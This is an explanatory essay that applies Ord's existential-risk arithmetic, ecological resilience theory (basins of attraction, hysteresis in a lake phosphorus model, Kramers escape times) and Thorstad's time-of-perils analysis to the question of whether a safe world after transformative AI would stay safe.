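# Is a safe world after transformative AI a stable basin or a fragile equilibrium?

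## What is existential security, and what would it mean for it to maintain itself?

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's future is low and stays low. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020) as the first goal of a long-run strategy for humanity. If humanity gets through the arrival of very powerful AI and the risk falls, would it stay low on its own, stay low only while people worked to keep it low, or gradually rise again?

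*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under a more detailed version of the definition, AI could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists on some world-changing technology, by doing most of the jobs that people held in 2016 at a similar cost, or by transforming surveillance or weapons. The term describes AI's effect on the world, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe its ability. AGI is a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the human level in nearly every field. A system could be transformative without being either if it greatly sped up a few important sciences but remained poor at everything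 else.

In a Future of Life Institute interview about the book *The Precipice*, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Potential here means the range of futures still open to humanity. Extinction would reduce that range to a single future, while an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would leave only a few poor ones. Ord roughly estimated the total risk over the coming century at 1 in 6, and the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000. By these estimates, almost all the risk comes from human activity, and Ord worried most about AI and engineered pandemics.

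### How low, and for how long

Ord divides the task of reaching existential security into preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. Preserving it means surviving the dangers already at hand. Protecting it means setting up lasting safeguards so that later dangers never become serious. He compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to becoming a society that no longer keeps starting fires.

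Some arithmetic in Ord's book shows why the second task matters. If humanity cut existential risk to 1% per century and held it there, its chance of surviving 100 centuries would be about 37% (0.99^100), and its chance of surviving 1,000 would be about 0.004% (0.99^1000). On average, humanity would last another 100 centuries, a twentieth as long as it has already existed.

Now let the risk start at the same 1% but fall by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

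0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 0.905

so humanity has about a 90.5% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however many centuries pass. The two futures look identical in their first century and hardly differ in their second.

The two cases differ in what their risks add up to. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, provided none has happened before. In Ord's second case the hazard rates sum to 10% (1% divided by one-tenth), so the chance that catastrophe ever happens is at most 10%. In the first case the sum grows without limit. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the general rule for a hazard rate that varies continuously over time. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−R), where R, the cumulative risk, is the total of the hazard rate over all future time. This chance is above zero only if R is finite. Existential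 security also requires R to be small, since a cumulative risk of 3 leaves a survival chance of only 5%.

A hazard rate can fall towards zero and still add up to infinity if it falls too slowly. Hazards of 1%, then a half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1% and so on have no finite sum. If they instead fall from 1% to a quarter of 1%, a ninth of 1%, a sixteenth of 1% and so on, they add up to about 1.64%. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) studies such sequences for anything that might last, from computer files to civilisations. In one example, someone keeps data on a hard drive with an even chance of lasting the year, adds one independent copy every year, and replaces any that fail. The data then have about a 29% chance of lasting forever, because the simultaneous failure of all the copies quickly becomes very unlikely. But any constant yearly chance, however tiny, of an event that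 destroys every copy at once, such as the giant comet Eubanks mentions, reduces the chance of lasting forever to zero.

Humanity may not need security that lasts forever, though. Michael Aird, commenting on Ord's book, pointed out that a constant risk is good enough if it is extremely low and the future is finite. If the future ends when the last stars die in a trillion years, and the risk stays at 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk is about 1%. The slowly falling sequence above also does better over a finite future, adding up to about 24% over the same trillion years, which is uncomfortably high but far from infinite. Still, Aird's constant rate is demanding. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural hazards alone carry a risk below 1 in 870,000 per year. The true natural rate may be far lower, but that upper bound is more than 100 million times Aird's figure.

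So the hazard rate may rise now and then, and may even stop falling at some very low level, as long as the total risk remains small. This condition doesn't specify what would keep the risk small for thousands of centuries, and definitions of existential security can be ambiguous on the same point. For instance, the EA Forum's *Existential security* entry describes "a stable state of negligible existential risk". "Stable" could mean only that the risk stays low, or it could mean that something brings the risk back down whenever it rises, which is a much stronger claim.

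### A ball in a valley

Ecologists often explain stability with a ball on a hilly surface. The ball's position stands for the present state of a system, such as a lake or a society, and the slopes stand for the forces acting on it. The system is in equilibrium when these forces balance, so that the ball stays where it is until something disturbs it. A ball at the bottom of a valley and a ball balanced on a hilltop are both in equilibrium, but after a small push the first rolls back and the second rolls away, so only the first is in a stable state. A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the ball would roll to that state.

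In a real system, the slopes represent feedback. A stabilising feedback counteracts a departure from the present state, and a reinforcing feedback enlarges it. *Resilience reconciled* (Allen, Angeler and colleagues, 2019) mentions landscapes where fire and the vegetation that promotes fire keep each other going. A big enough disturbance breaks such a pattern and carries the ball over the ridge into another valley. Ecologists call this a regime shift. The textbook case is a clear lake that turns turbid and takes substantial work to clear again. Ecologists define a system's resilience as the size of disturbance it can absorb without such a shift. Basins can also grow, shrink and disappear, so a system may lose its stability before anything has visibly gone wrong.

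The same picture applies to societies of people, firms and machines. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines a basin mathematically for systems with many actors, and notes that adding one powerful optimiser can move such a system from one basin to another.

For existential security, the ball's position represents the level of danger in the world, and a disturbance is anything that raises the danger without itself being an existential catastrophe. For example, in a world some decades after transformative AI, where existential risk is low, a new laboratory technique might suddenly make deadly pathogens much easier to design. Three things might be true of this world.

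It might sit in a **self-maintaining basin**. The new threat makes people want better detection and faster vaccines. Companies and governments supply them for their own ordinary reasons, and the hazard rate comes back down even if nobody was trying to ensure humanity's survival.

It might be an **actively maintained state**. Here too the hazard rate comes back down, but only because some agent (such as an inspectorate, or an AI system with that job) noticed the technique and restricted it. If the agent had lost its budget the year before, the hazard rate would have gone up and stayed up.

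Or it might be a **fragile equilibrium**, in which the basin is very small or missing. Perhaps risk was low because two rival powers each held back from biological weapons as long as the other did. The new technique gives one of them a reason to stop holding back, the other follows, and nothing pushes them back to restraint.

The line between the first two depends on what counts as part of the system. A house and its thermostat together are stable, because they return to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, but the house alone is not. A fair test is whether anything would correct the maintainer's failure. If voters, courts or rival agencies would reliably replace a failed inspectorate, the inspectorate is one of the basin's own feedbacks. Otherwise, the world is safe only while the inspectorate keeps working.

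Ord's description of existential security supports both views. Safeguards that make it "almost impossible to fail" suggest a stable basin, but a fixed budget of risk that each generation has to share out with great care suggests ongoing maintenance. Ord thinks a constant effort might be enough to keep the risk falling, because some work, such as building good institutions, reduces the risk in many later centuries at once. Researchers dispute whether the risk would fall, and even if it did, people would have to keep making that effort.

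Even a stable basin would not guarantee existential security. If every century brings the same small chance of a shock like Eubanks's comet that is large enough to push the world out of the basin and into catastrophe, the hazard rate is constant. Ord's first case then applies, no matter how reliably the world recovers from smaller shocks. For the total risk to stay small over an unlimited future, the basin has to keep getting deeper or the large shocks have to keep getting rarer. A fragile equilibrium could last a long time if, by luck, nothing disturbed it.

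### A stable world can be a terrible one

A stable state can be a bad one. Allen and colleagues observe that poverty traps and oppressive dictatorships can be highly resilient, and that low resilience is an advantage in a bad state because it makes the state easier to leave. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the globe and people can never free themselves. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, counts such a permanent regime as an existential catastrophe, along with a future in which evolutionary processes irreversibly wear away everything of value.

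By Ord's definition, a world government that abolished every risk of extinction but then ruled by terror forever would not have achieved existential security, because the existential catastrophe would already have happened. A safe world, as meant here, keeps the risk low and a wide range of good futures open. These two requirements can conflict, since whatever keeps the risk low for thousands of centuries may also restrict much else. Lock-in is the general term for an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. A lasting safeguard is itself a small lock-in, since its purpose is to make certain outcomes very unlikely. Ord told Fitch that institutions that must never fail even once might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way without anyone recognising it.

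### Who has asked the question

Few people have asked directly whether a good world after advanced AI would be stable. The clearest attempt is a series of workshops that began on 14 July 2025 with one on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", organised by David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit (Schaeffer 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). They planned to examine "which positive equilibria are stable, if any", whether future civilisations have several basins of attraction, and what evidence could show which trajectory the world is on (*Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*).

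The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes talks that approached this question from many angles. Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative values can survive against agents that only want to multiply and consume. Tianyi Alex Qiu presented empirical work on a cultural feedback loop in which AI output shapes what people write and so entrenches particular beliefs. Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states into treating their own citizens worse. Liam Patell disagreed, replying with a game-theory argument that when only two states compete, there is an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare. Their exchange came closest to directly testing the announcement's question, and the answer depended on the number of competitors.

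In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests still count after AGI. The best available plan seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Duvenaud regretted not pressing the speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones, partly because this would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the field is. One hope for the workshop was that more people would realise "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but Duvenaud worried that a calm gathering of experts would give the opposite impression.

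A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025. The call for a third, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (Berkeley, May 2026), still opened with the question of what "good stable states" humanity might hope to reach.

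## What makes a state stable, according to resilience theory?

Resilience theory studies how much disturbance a system can take before it turns into something else. It began in ecology, at a time when most ecologists expected a disturbed ecosystem to return to one natural end state. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, argued that an ecosystem can have several basins of attraction and that ecologists were using "stability" for two different properties.

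Holling used "stability" to mean how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, though "recovery rate" is a clearer term. He used "resilience" to mean how much disturbance the system can absorb while its parts keep the same relationships to each other.

A system can be very resilient but not very stable, in Holling's sense of those terms. One example is the forest of eastern Canada, where an insect called the spruce budworm attacks balsam fir. Holling counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s, with the insect extremely rare in between. While it is rare, predators and parasites hold its numbers down and the fir slowly crowds out the spruce and birch. Once the fir is mature, a run of unusually dry years lets the budworm multiply faster than its enemies can respond. It then kills so much fir that its own numbers collapse, and spruce and birch can grow back along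 with young fir. The same community of species has persisted for centuries even though the budworm's numbers never settle.

Lake Michigan's trout were the reverse. Fishers caught around six million pounds of them a year from 1898 to 1940, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The trigger seems to have been the sea lamprey, a predator that spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. But lampreys were still scarce when the trout collapsed. In Holling's view, decades of heavy fishing had already used up the trout's resilience, and something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey hadn't come.

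Forty years of steady catches were therefore almost no evidence of how big a shock the trout could survive. A long record of low existential risk would be similarly weak evidence of how big a shock a safe world could survive, because a state in a wide basin looks the same as one in a narrow basin until a large shock hits it.

Holling proposed two measures of resilience. The area of the basin helps determine whether a chance shift in the system's state will carry it outside. The height of the lowest point on the rim measures how much the system's forces would have to change before the basin disappeared. He admitted that both measures require an immense amount of knowledge about a system. They usually can't be determined for real ecosystems, but they can be calculated exactly for a simple enough model.

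### A lake with two states

The standard model comes from Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*. Eutrophication is what happens when fertiliser and sewage put too much phosphorus into a lake, so that algae thrive and the water turns murky. The model has one equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, and dx/dt is how fast it is changing. The inflow, a, is the phosphorus arriving from farms and towns. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (Koutsimpela and Loulakis, 2023) describes the loss, bx, as phosphorus that sinks, flows out or ends up in other living things. The last term is recycling, the phosphorus that comes back up from the lake bed. Recycling is close to zero in clean water, climbs steeply as x increases, and levels off at 1. It reaches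 half of that maximum when x = 1, which fixes the units.

Loss is a stabilising feedback, since more phosphorus means faster removal. Recycling is a reinforcing feedback, since more phosphorus in the water releases more from the sediment. Real shallow lakes have several feedbacks of both kinds. According to *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001), underwater plants keep a lake clear by holding the sediment down and taking up nutrients. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and fish stir up the bare mud, and the tiny animals that eat algae have nowhere to hide from fish.

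The lake is in equilibrium when dx/dt = 0, which means

a = bx − x²/(1 + x²)

Take b = 0.52. As x increases from zero, the right-hand side climbs to a peak, falls to a trough and then climbs for good. For any inflow between the trough and the peak, three values of x satisfy the equation. The lowest is the clear state, the highest is the turbid state, and the middle one is the ridge between them. The peak and the trough are where the slope of the right-hand side is zero:

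b = 2x/(1 + x²)²

With b = 0.52 this holds at x ≈ 0.314 and x ≈ 0.960. Putting those values back into the equation for a gives

peak: 0.52 × 0.314 − 0.0986/1.0986 ≈ 0.0735

trough: 0.52 × 0.960 − 0.9216/1.9216 ≈ 0.0196

So the clear state exists only while the inflow is below about 0.074, and the turbid state only while it is above about 0.020.

Suppose the inflow starts at 0.05 and slowly increases. The water gets a little dirtier as x rises to 0.31. Then the inflow passes 0.074, the clear state disappears, and x climbs to about 1.44 with no further change in the inflow. If the farmers then cut the inflow back to 0.05, where the lake used to be clear, x falls only to 1.31. They have to get the inflow below 0.020, nearly three-quarters less than the level at which the lake tipped, before x drops to about 0.04 and the water clears.

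This is hysteresis, and *Network resilience* (2020) measures its strength by the distance between the two thresholds, here about 0.054. Hysteresis disappears if b is above about 0.65, because the peak and trough vanish and the lake has only one state for each inflow, so every change is reversible. If b is below 0.5, the trough is below zero, and the lake stays turbid even if the inflow stops completely. At b = 0.52, the lake can only just recover.

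The model also shows what happens to the clear state's basin before the tipping point:

| Inflow a | Clear state x | Ridge x | Distance to ridge | Recovery rate | Depth of basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.066 | 0.750 | 0.684 | 0.39 | 0.0182 |
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.579 | 0.453 | 0.28 | 0.0069 |
| 0.07 | 0.236 | 0.401 | 0.165 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |

The recovery rate is the share of a small displacement that initially disappears per unit of time. Depth is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, if the slope at each point equals the strength of the push back towards the floor. As the inflow rises from 0.03 to 0.07, the phosphorus in the water rises by only 0.17, but the basin loses about three-quarters of its width and 98% of its depth. Holling's two properties decline together here, which is why ecologists have tried to use slow recovery as a warning sign. But the two don't have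 to go together, as the budworm forest shows.

Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, point out that people often confuse "threshold" with "tipping point". In the strict mathematical sense, a threshold is the value of the state at the ridge between two basins (x = 0.579 when the inflow is 0.05). A tipping point is a value of the outside conditions at which a basin appears or disappears (an inflow of 0.0735). A safe world could therefore be far from a threshold but close to a tipping point.

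### Fast and slow variables

In the one-equation model, people control the inflow, but in a real lake some conditions also change very slowly on their own. *Time scale of resilience loss* adds a second equation for the phosphorus stored in the sediment. In that version, the water loses up to 85% of its phosphorus per year, most of it to the sediment. The sediment loses only 0.1% of its stock per year to permanent burial, and at most another 1.9% to the water.

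Phosphorus in the water is therefore the fast variable and phosphorus in the sediment is the slow one. The amount in the sediment hardly changes over a few years, so the landscape stays roughly fixed, but over decades it changes enough to reshape that landscape. The model's published constants imply that a second valley, the turbid state, can exist only once the sediment holds more than about 53 grams of phosphorus per square metre. This valley can open up while the water is still clear. Clear water takes up very little phosphorus from the sediment, so someone testing only the water would barely notice the change.

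Soil can be even slower. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports ecologist Stephen Carpenter's conclusion that over-fertilised farmland will keep adding phosphorus to lakes unless soil management changes substantially.

In a safe world after transformative AI, slow variables might include the number of people who still understand a critical system, or how widely dangerous knowledge has spread. The yearly level of risk would be a fast variable, and it could stay flat for decades while changes in the slow variables wore down the basin.

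### Four ways out of a basin

**The basin can vanish.** This happens to the lake when the inflow slowly increases past 0.074. The valley floor rises until it meets the ridge, and the ball rolls away even without a shock.

**Small shocks can accumulate.** With an inflow of 0.05, a single spill that adds 0.2 to x is harmless, because the ridge is 0.453 away and the lake recovers. But if such a spill happens more often than about once every nine time units, each one arrives before the lake has recovered from the last, and x eventually climbs over the ridge. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) studies this in a similar lake model. It shows that for very small, very frequent spills, the most the lake can take per unit of time equals the amount by which the steady inflow could increase before the clear state vanished. In the lake above, that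 is 0.0735 − 0.05, or about 0.024. Random shocks can also push x over the ridge when several fall close together. Koutsimpela and Loulakis note that a lake with random fluctuations will eventually move between its two states even if nothing else changes.

**A single shock can be enough to switch the system to its other state.** At an inflow of 0.05, the shock has to add more than 0.453 to do this, but at 0.07 it only has to add more than 0.165. In simulations of shallow lakes, mowing the underwater plants can have this effect. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* explains that one strong disturbance may switch the lake from one state to the other when nutrients are between the two critical levels. Whether a single shock causes a switch depends on resilience in Holling's sense, not on the speed of recovery.

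**Conditions can change faster than the system can follow.** If the valley slides sideways without changing shape, the ball rolls after it but lags behind. If the pull towards the valley floor grows in proportion to distance, the lag settles at the valley's speed divided by the recovery rate. Suppose the ball closes 10% of the gap each year and the ridge is 3 units from the floor. If the valley moves 0.2 units a year, the ball trails the floor by 2 units and stays in the valley. At 0.4 units a year, it would need to trail by 4 units, so the ridge overtakes it. The valley is as deep as ever throughout, and the ball would have stayed in it if the same change had taken twice as long.

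This last route makes Holling's distinction matter in practice. The fastest change the ball can survive is the recovery rate multiplied by the distance to the ridge, so a system that recovers slowly needs a wider basin to survive the same rate of change. A regulator that handles each new technology well but takes ten years to do it might cope while technology changes slowly and then fail when change speeds up.

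The routes also combine. Fishing shrank the basin of the Lake Michigan trout and the lamprey then pushed the trout out of it, so the collapse can't easily be attributed to either one alone.

### How long a basin lasts under random shocks

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out in 1940 how long a particle stays in a valley while random molecular collisions jostle it. Write D for the depth of the valley and σ² for the variance of the random pushes that add up over one unit of time. If the pushes are small and the valley is deep compared with them, the mean time to escape is approximately

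T ≈ C × exp(2D/σ²)

where C depends on how sharply the floor and the ridge curve. The depth is inside an exponential, so modest changes in it have enormous effects. With σ² = 0.002, the lake with an inflow of 0.05 would stay clear for about 32,000 time units on average. Reducing the inflow to 0.03 makes the basin less than three times as deep, but the lake then stays clear about 80,000 times as long.

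Applying this formula to existential risk is a new inference that neither Kramers nor the ecologists made. Suppose a safe world sits in a basin of fixed depth with constant noise, and leaving the basin leads to catastrophe. After each ordinary shock, the world settles back towards the valley floor. A century of near misses therefore leaves it no closer to the ridge than a quiet century does, and its chance of escaping is the same in every century. If T is 100 centuries, the hazard rate is about 1% per century forever, which is the first case in Ord's arithmetic. A deeper basin only postpones the catastrophe, though perhaps for an extremely long time. If only one escape in ten ended in catastrophe, the hazard would be ten times smaller but still constant, so this too would only postpone catastrophe.

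We can also use Kramers' formula to calculate how fast the basin would have to improve. In Ord's second case, the hazard falls by a tenth each century. Since 0.9 = exp(−0.105), the exponent 2D/σ² has to increase by about 0.105 per century. If C is one century, a hazard of 1% corresponds to an exponent of 4.6, which would have to double in about 44 centuries and reach about 15 after 100. Humanity could achieve this by making the basin more than three times as deep, by cutting the variance of the shocks to less than a third, or by combining the two.

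The need for an ever-falling risk sounds less daunting in these terms, because steady additions to the exponent cut the hazard by a steady percentage. The additions can even shrink, though they can't stop. If the exponent rises by twice the natural logarithm of the number of centuries, it gains 1.4 in the second century and only 0.02 in the hundredth. The hazard then falls from 1% in the first century to a quarter of 1% in the second and a ninth of 1% in the third, which is fast enough to keep the total small. If the exponent rises half as fast, the total is infinite.

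All of this assumes that the noise consists of many small pushes, and large shocks behave differently. Suppose that, for any given size, shocks at least twice as large are only 2.8 times rarer. The hazard then depends on the distance to the ridge, and doubling that distance makes escape only 2.8 times less likely. For the hazard to fall by a tenth each century, the basin would have to widen by about 7% every century, making it more than 1,100 times as wide after 100 centuries. A slower schedule could still keep the total hazard finite, but for a world whose main danger is rare giant shocks, making those shocks rarer seems more promising than widening the basin.

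### Do real ecosystems have alternative stable states?

The lake model shows that two stable states are possible, but ecologists have become less sure whether actual lakes have them.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from whole lakes that failed to recover. Meyers, an ecosystem researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80%. By 1981 the lake was still starved of oxygen because its sediment was releasing phosphorus. Holling describes Windermere in England, where an experimental fishery that began in 1939 drastically reduced the perch. Nobody had removed perch from the lake's North Basin since 1947, but their numbers showed no tendency to return to the old level. Herring in Lake Erie also stayed scarce after fishing eased. Holling conceded that his sample of cases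 was "inevitably biased" and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely.

These cases suggest, but don't prove, that a system can have more than one stable state. A lake that is still murky after eight years may be in a second stable state, or it may be slowly returning to its only one as its sediment releases stored nutrients. Telling these apart would require observing the lake for longer than the sediment takes to change, which is decades at least.

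The strongest challenge is from *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023), which compared nutrient levels with chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. A single year's data is too noisy to show whether lakes have two states. But if they do, averaging over several years should separate them into a clear group and a turbid group. A straight line through all the lakes would then fit no better than it fits a single year's data, and the chlorophyll values would form two humps. Simulated lakes with two states showed this pattern.

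In the 99 real lakes with five years of data, nutrient levels explained about 71% of the variation in chlorophyll in a single year and 84% in the five-year averages. The chlorophyll values had a single peak. Davidson and colleagues conclude that these lakes respond to nutrients gradually and predictably, and that explaining their behavior doesn't require alternative equilibria. This is a serious result because shallow lakes are supposed to be the best example of the theory.

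Rocha and colleagues reply that the theory is about the phosphorus entering a lake, while the data are about the phosphorus already in the water. This is a good objection to part of the test. In the model above, the two states differ in x, the phosphorus in the water. If algae simply follow x, a plot of algae against x is a straight line even though x jumps. Davidson and colleagues' straight line is therefore evidence against the idea that a lake can be clear or turbid at the same phosphorus concentration, but much weaker evidence against Carpenter's model. The single hump is harder to reconcile with the model, since lakes that jump over the middle values should leave a gap there. Differences between lakes in depth and loss rate might blur the gap, but someone would have to test that.

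*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) examined 36 meta-analyses of how ecosystems respond to pressures from global change. In 23 of them, the size of the response changed with the strength of the pressure, but the team could hardly ever find a point at which the response suddenly increased. Ian Donohue said that pinpointing thresholds in the existing data was impossible "in virtually all cases" (Trinity College Dublin's *Ecosystem tipping points unhelpful for developing environmental policies*). Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that safe limits for such pressures probably can't be quantified.

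Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, defended the search for thresholds but called for a wider range of methods. Juan Rocha co-wrote that paper, and in the later review, Rocha and colleagues attribute the missing thresholds to overly noisy data. They also list positive evidence. The Regime Shifts Database describes over 30 types of shift and over 3,500 cases, though it includes only those for which someone has proposed a feedback mechanism. Rainfall observations suggest that forest turns into savanna below about 1,500 mm a year, while savanna turns back into forest only above about 2,000 mm, which is the kind of gap hysteresis should produce.

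Both camps may be right, since thresholds could exist but be impossible to find in noisy data, which would make them hard to avoid. Still, the evidence doesn't support treating alternative stable states as the default. Davidson and colleagues mention a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, very few of which met strict criteria. Proving hysteresis requires pushing a system past a threshold and then bringing it back, which Rocha and colleagues consider impossible or unethical in many real cases.

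On the sceptics' picture, the risk to a safe world would respond to conditions the way chlorophyll responds to nutrients in Davidson and colleagues' lakes. There would be no tipping point, and people could restore whatever they had undone with the same amount of effort. But there would also be no basin keeping risk low as conditions got worse, so risk would rise as safeguards weakened. Reversibility would also help only before an existential catastrophe, which can't be undone however risk behaved beforehand.

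### Resilience of what, to what?

Nobody has an equation for civilisation like the one for the lake. Rocha and colleagues warn that terms such as "basin of attraction" have precise mathematical definitions but that later writers sometimes use them as metaphors. To make testable claims with these terms, one first has to specify, as ecologists put it, resilience "of what" and "to what".

In *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience*, Anderies, Barfuss and colleagues (2022) treat a system's resilience as the resilience of a basin that a set of feedbacks maintains. A shock is a process that affects the system but isn't one of those feedbacks. Shocks and feedbacks are hard to tell apart in human societies. Anderies and colleagues point out that financial crises, pandemics and wars can arise from the system's own workings and still surprise everyone in it. The classification also depends on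 what the system includes. An arms race is a shock if the system is one well-run country, but it becomes a reinforcing feedback once the system includes both rivals.

Whether a loss counts as reversible can depend on what we include in the system. Rocha and colleagues give the example of Arctic summer sea ice. Some climate scientists now doubt that it has a tipping point, because the loss seems to show no hysteresis and the ice would come back if the climate cooled. But if the system also includes the species and human cultures that depend on the ice, the loss is irreversible, because they would not come back with the ice.

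A claim that a safe world is resilient therefore can't be checked unless it specifies at least a quantity, a system boundary, a disturbance and a time limit. One such claim is that after someone publishes an easy method for making a dangerous pathogen, the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic returns to its previous level within ten years, with today's health agencies counted as part of the system. That might be true even if the same claim about a stolen AI model were false. It might also be true over ten years but false over a hundred, if the agencies' expertise is a slow variable that is declining.

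People are also harder to model than phosphorus, because they can see a threshold coming, argue about it, and invent things that change the landscape. Rocha and colleagues say that the original mathematics doesn't handle this kind of adaptation well, and that modelling agents who come up with behaviour nobody programmed in is still an open problem. So even a carefully specified basin for a civilisation describes only the forces acting now, and could be out of date before anything disturbs the civilisation.

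### Systems that never stand still

A civilisation may have no stable basin to stay in. Anderies and colleagues think that the long-run development of societies is open-ended and that final resting states might not exist. They also think that humanity has already left the stable climate of the past 12,000 years or so and is moving towards a different state. In that case, the important question is whether humanity can still reach good states.

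Pathway resilience is roughly the share of paths open from the present state that lead to a "safe and just operating space", a range of conditions in which the planet's life-support systems keep working and everyone's basic needs are met. Suppose 60 of the 100 paths open to a society lead there, and a war then closes 30 of those and 10 of the others. Now 30 of the remaining 60 paths lead there, so pathway resilience has fallen from 60% to 50%, even if daily life looks the same as before.

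Anderies and colleagues tested the idea in a model of two regions that share one atmosphere. Each region has a population and a stock of capital. The regions grow, trade and pollute, and the climate has a tipping point. The results suggested that keeping the physical Earth system resilient is probably humanity's only chance of reaching the safe and just space. The share of good paths also depended on ideas of fairness combined with inequality between the regions.

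This picture seems more natural for a world after transformative AI than a ball at rest, because technology, institutions and values would presumably all keep changing. It also fits the fourth way out of a basin, which depends on whether a system can keep up with changing conditions.

The ratio has its own problems. Counting paths requires a way to estimate how likely each one is, and for a civilisation those likelihoods are most of what we want to know. The ratio also doesn't reflect how many paths are left. A society whose only remaining path leads to the safe and just space scores 100%, and so does a society with a thousand good paths and no bad ones, even though the second is far better off by Ord's definition of humanity's potential.

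## Would existential risk fall after the AI transition and stay low?

The time of perils hypothesis is the view that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many planets produce a species that learns to alter its world before it learns restraint. Some of these species limit themselves and survive, and the others perish. If the hypothesis is true and AI is the main danger of the period, the future of a world that survives the AI transition could resemble Ord's second case, in which the risks of all future centuries add up to a small total.

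### What high risk does to the value of the future

The philosopher David Thorstad showed how much depends on the hypothesis. *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

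With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If it survives, it gets this century and the expected future beyond it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. So the gain is

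fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's existential risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When risk is high, there is more to prevent, but humanity will probably not survive long afterward, and these two effects cancel out.

High risk lowers the value of cutting risk by a larger factor when the value of each century grows faster. If value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a present century when the risk per century, r, is 20%, and 50 present centuries when r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 and 49,950 present centuries. If value doesn't grow, even a 10% cut in the risk of every century is worth only five-ninths of a century when r is 20%.

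Thorstad's one promising way out is for the risk itself to drop. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, after which the risk falls from r to a lower level s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term can't exceed fv. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut when r is 20%, in units of one century's value.

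| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula gives 16.) Thorstad concludes that people who think risk is high can claim astronomical stakes only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who has the same chance each day this year. The first person should spend a lot on survival, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens and might do better to enjoy the time left.

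When the dangerous period is short, though, higher risk does make reducing it more valuable. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r = 1/N. If the period lasts two centuries and the later risk is very low, the value of a 10% cut in risk rises with the risk until it reaches about 50% per century. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the value rises only until the risk reaches about 5% per century.

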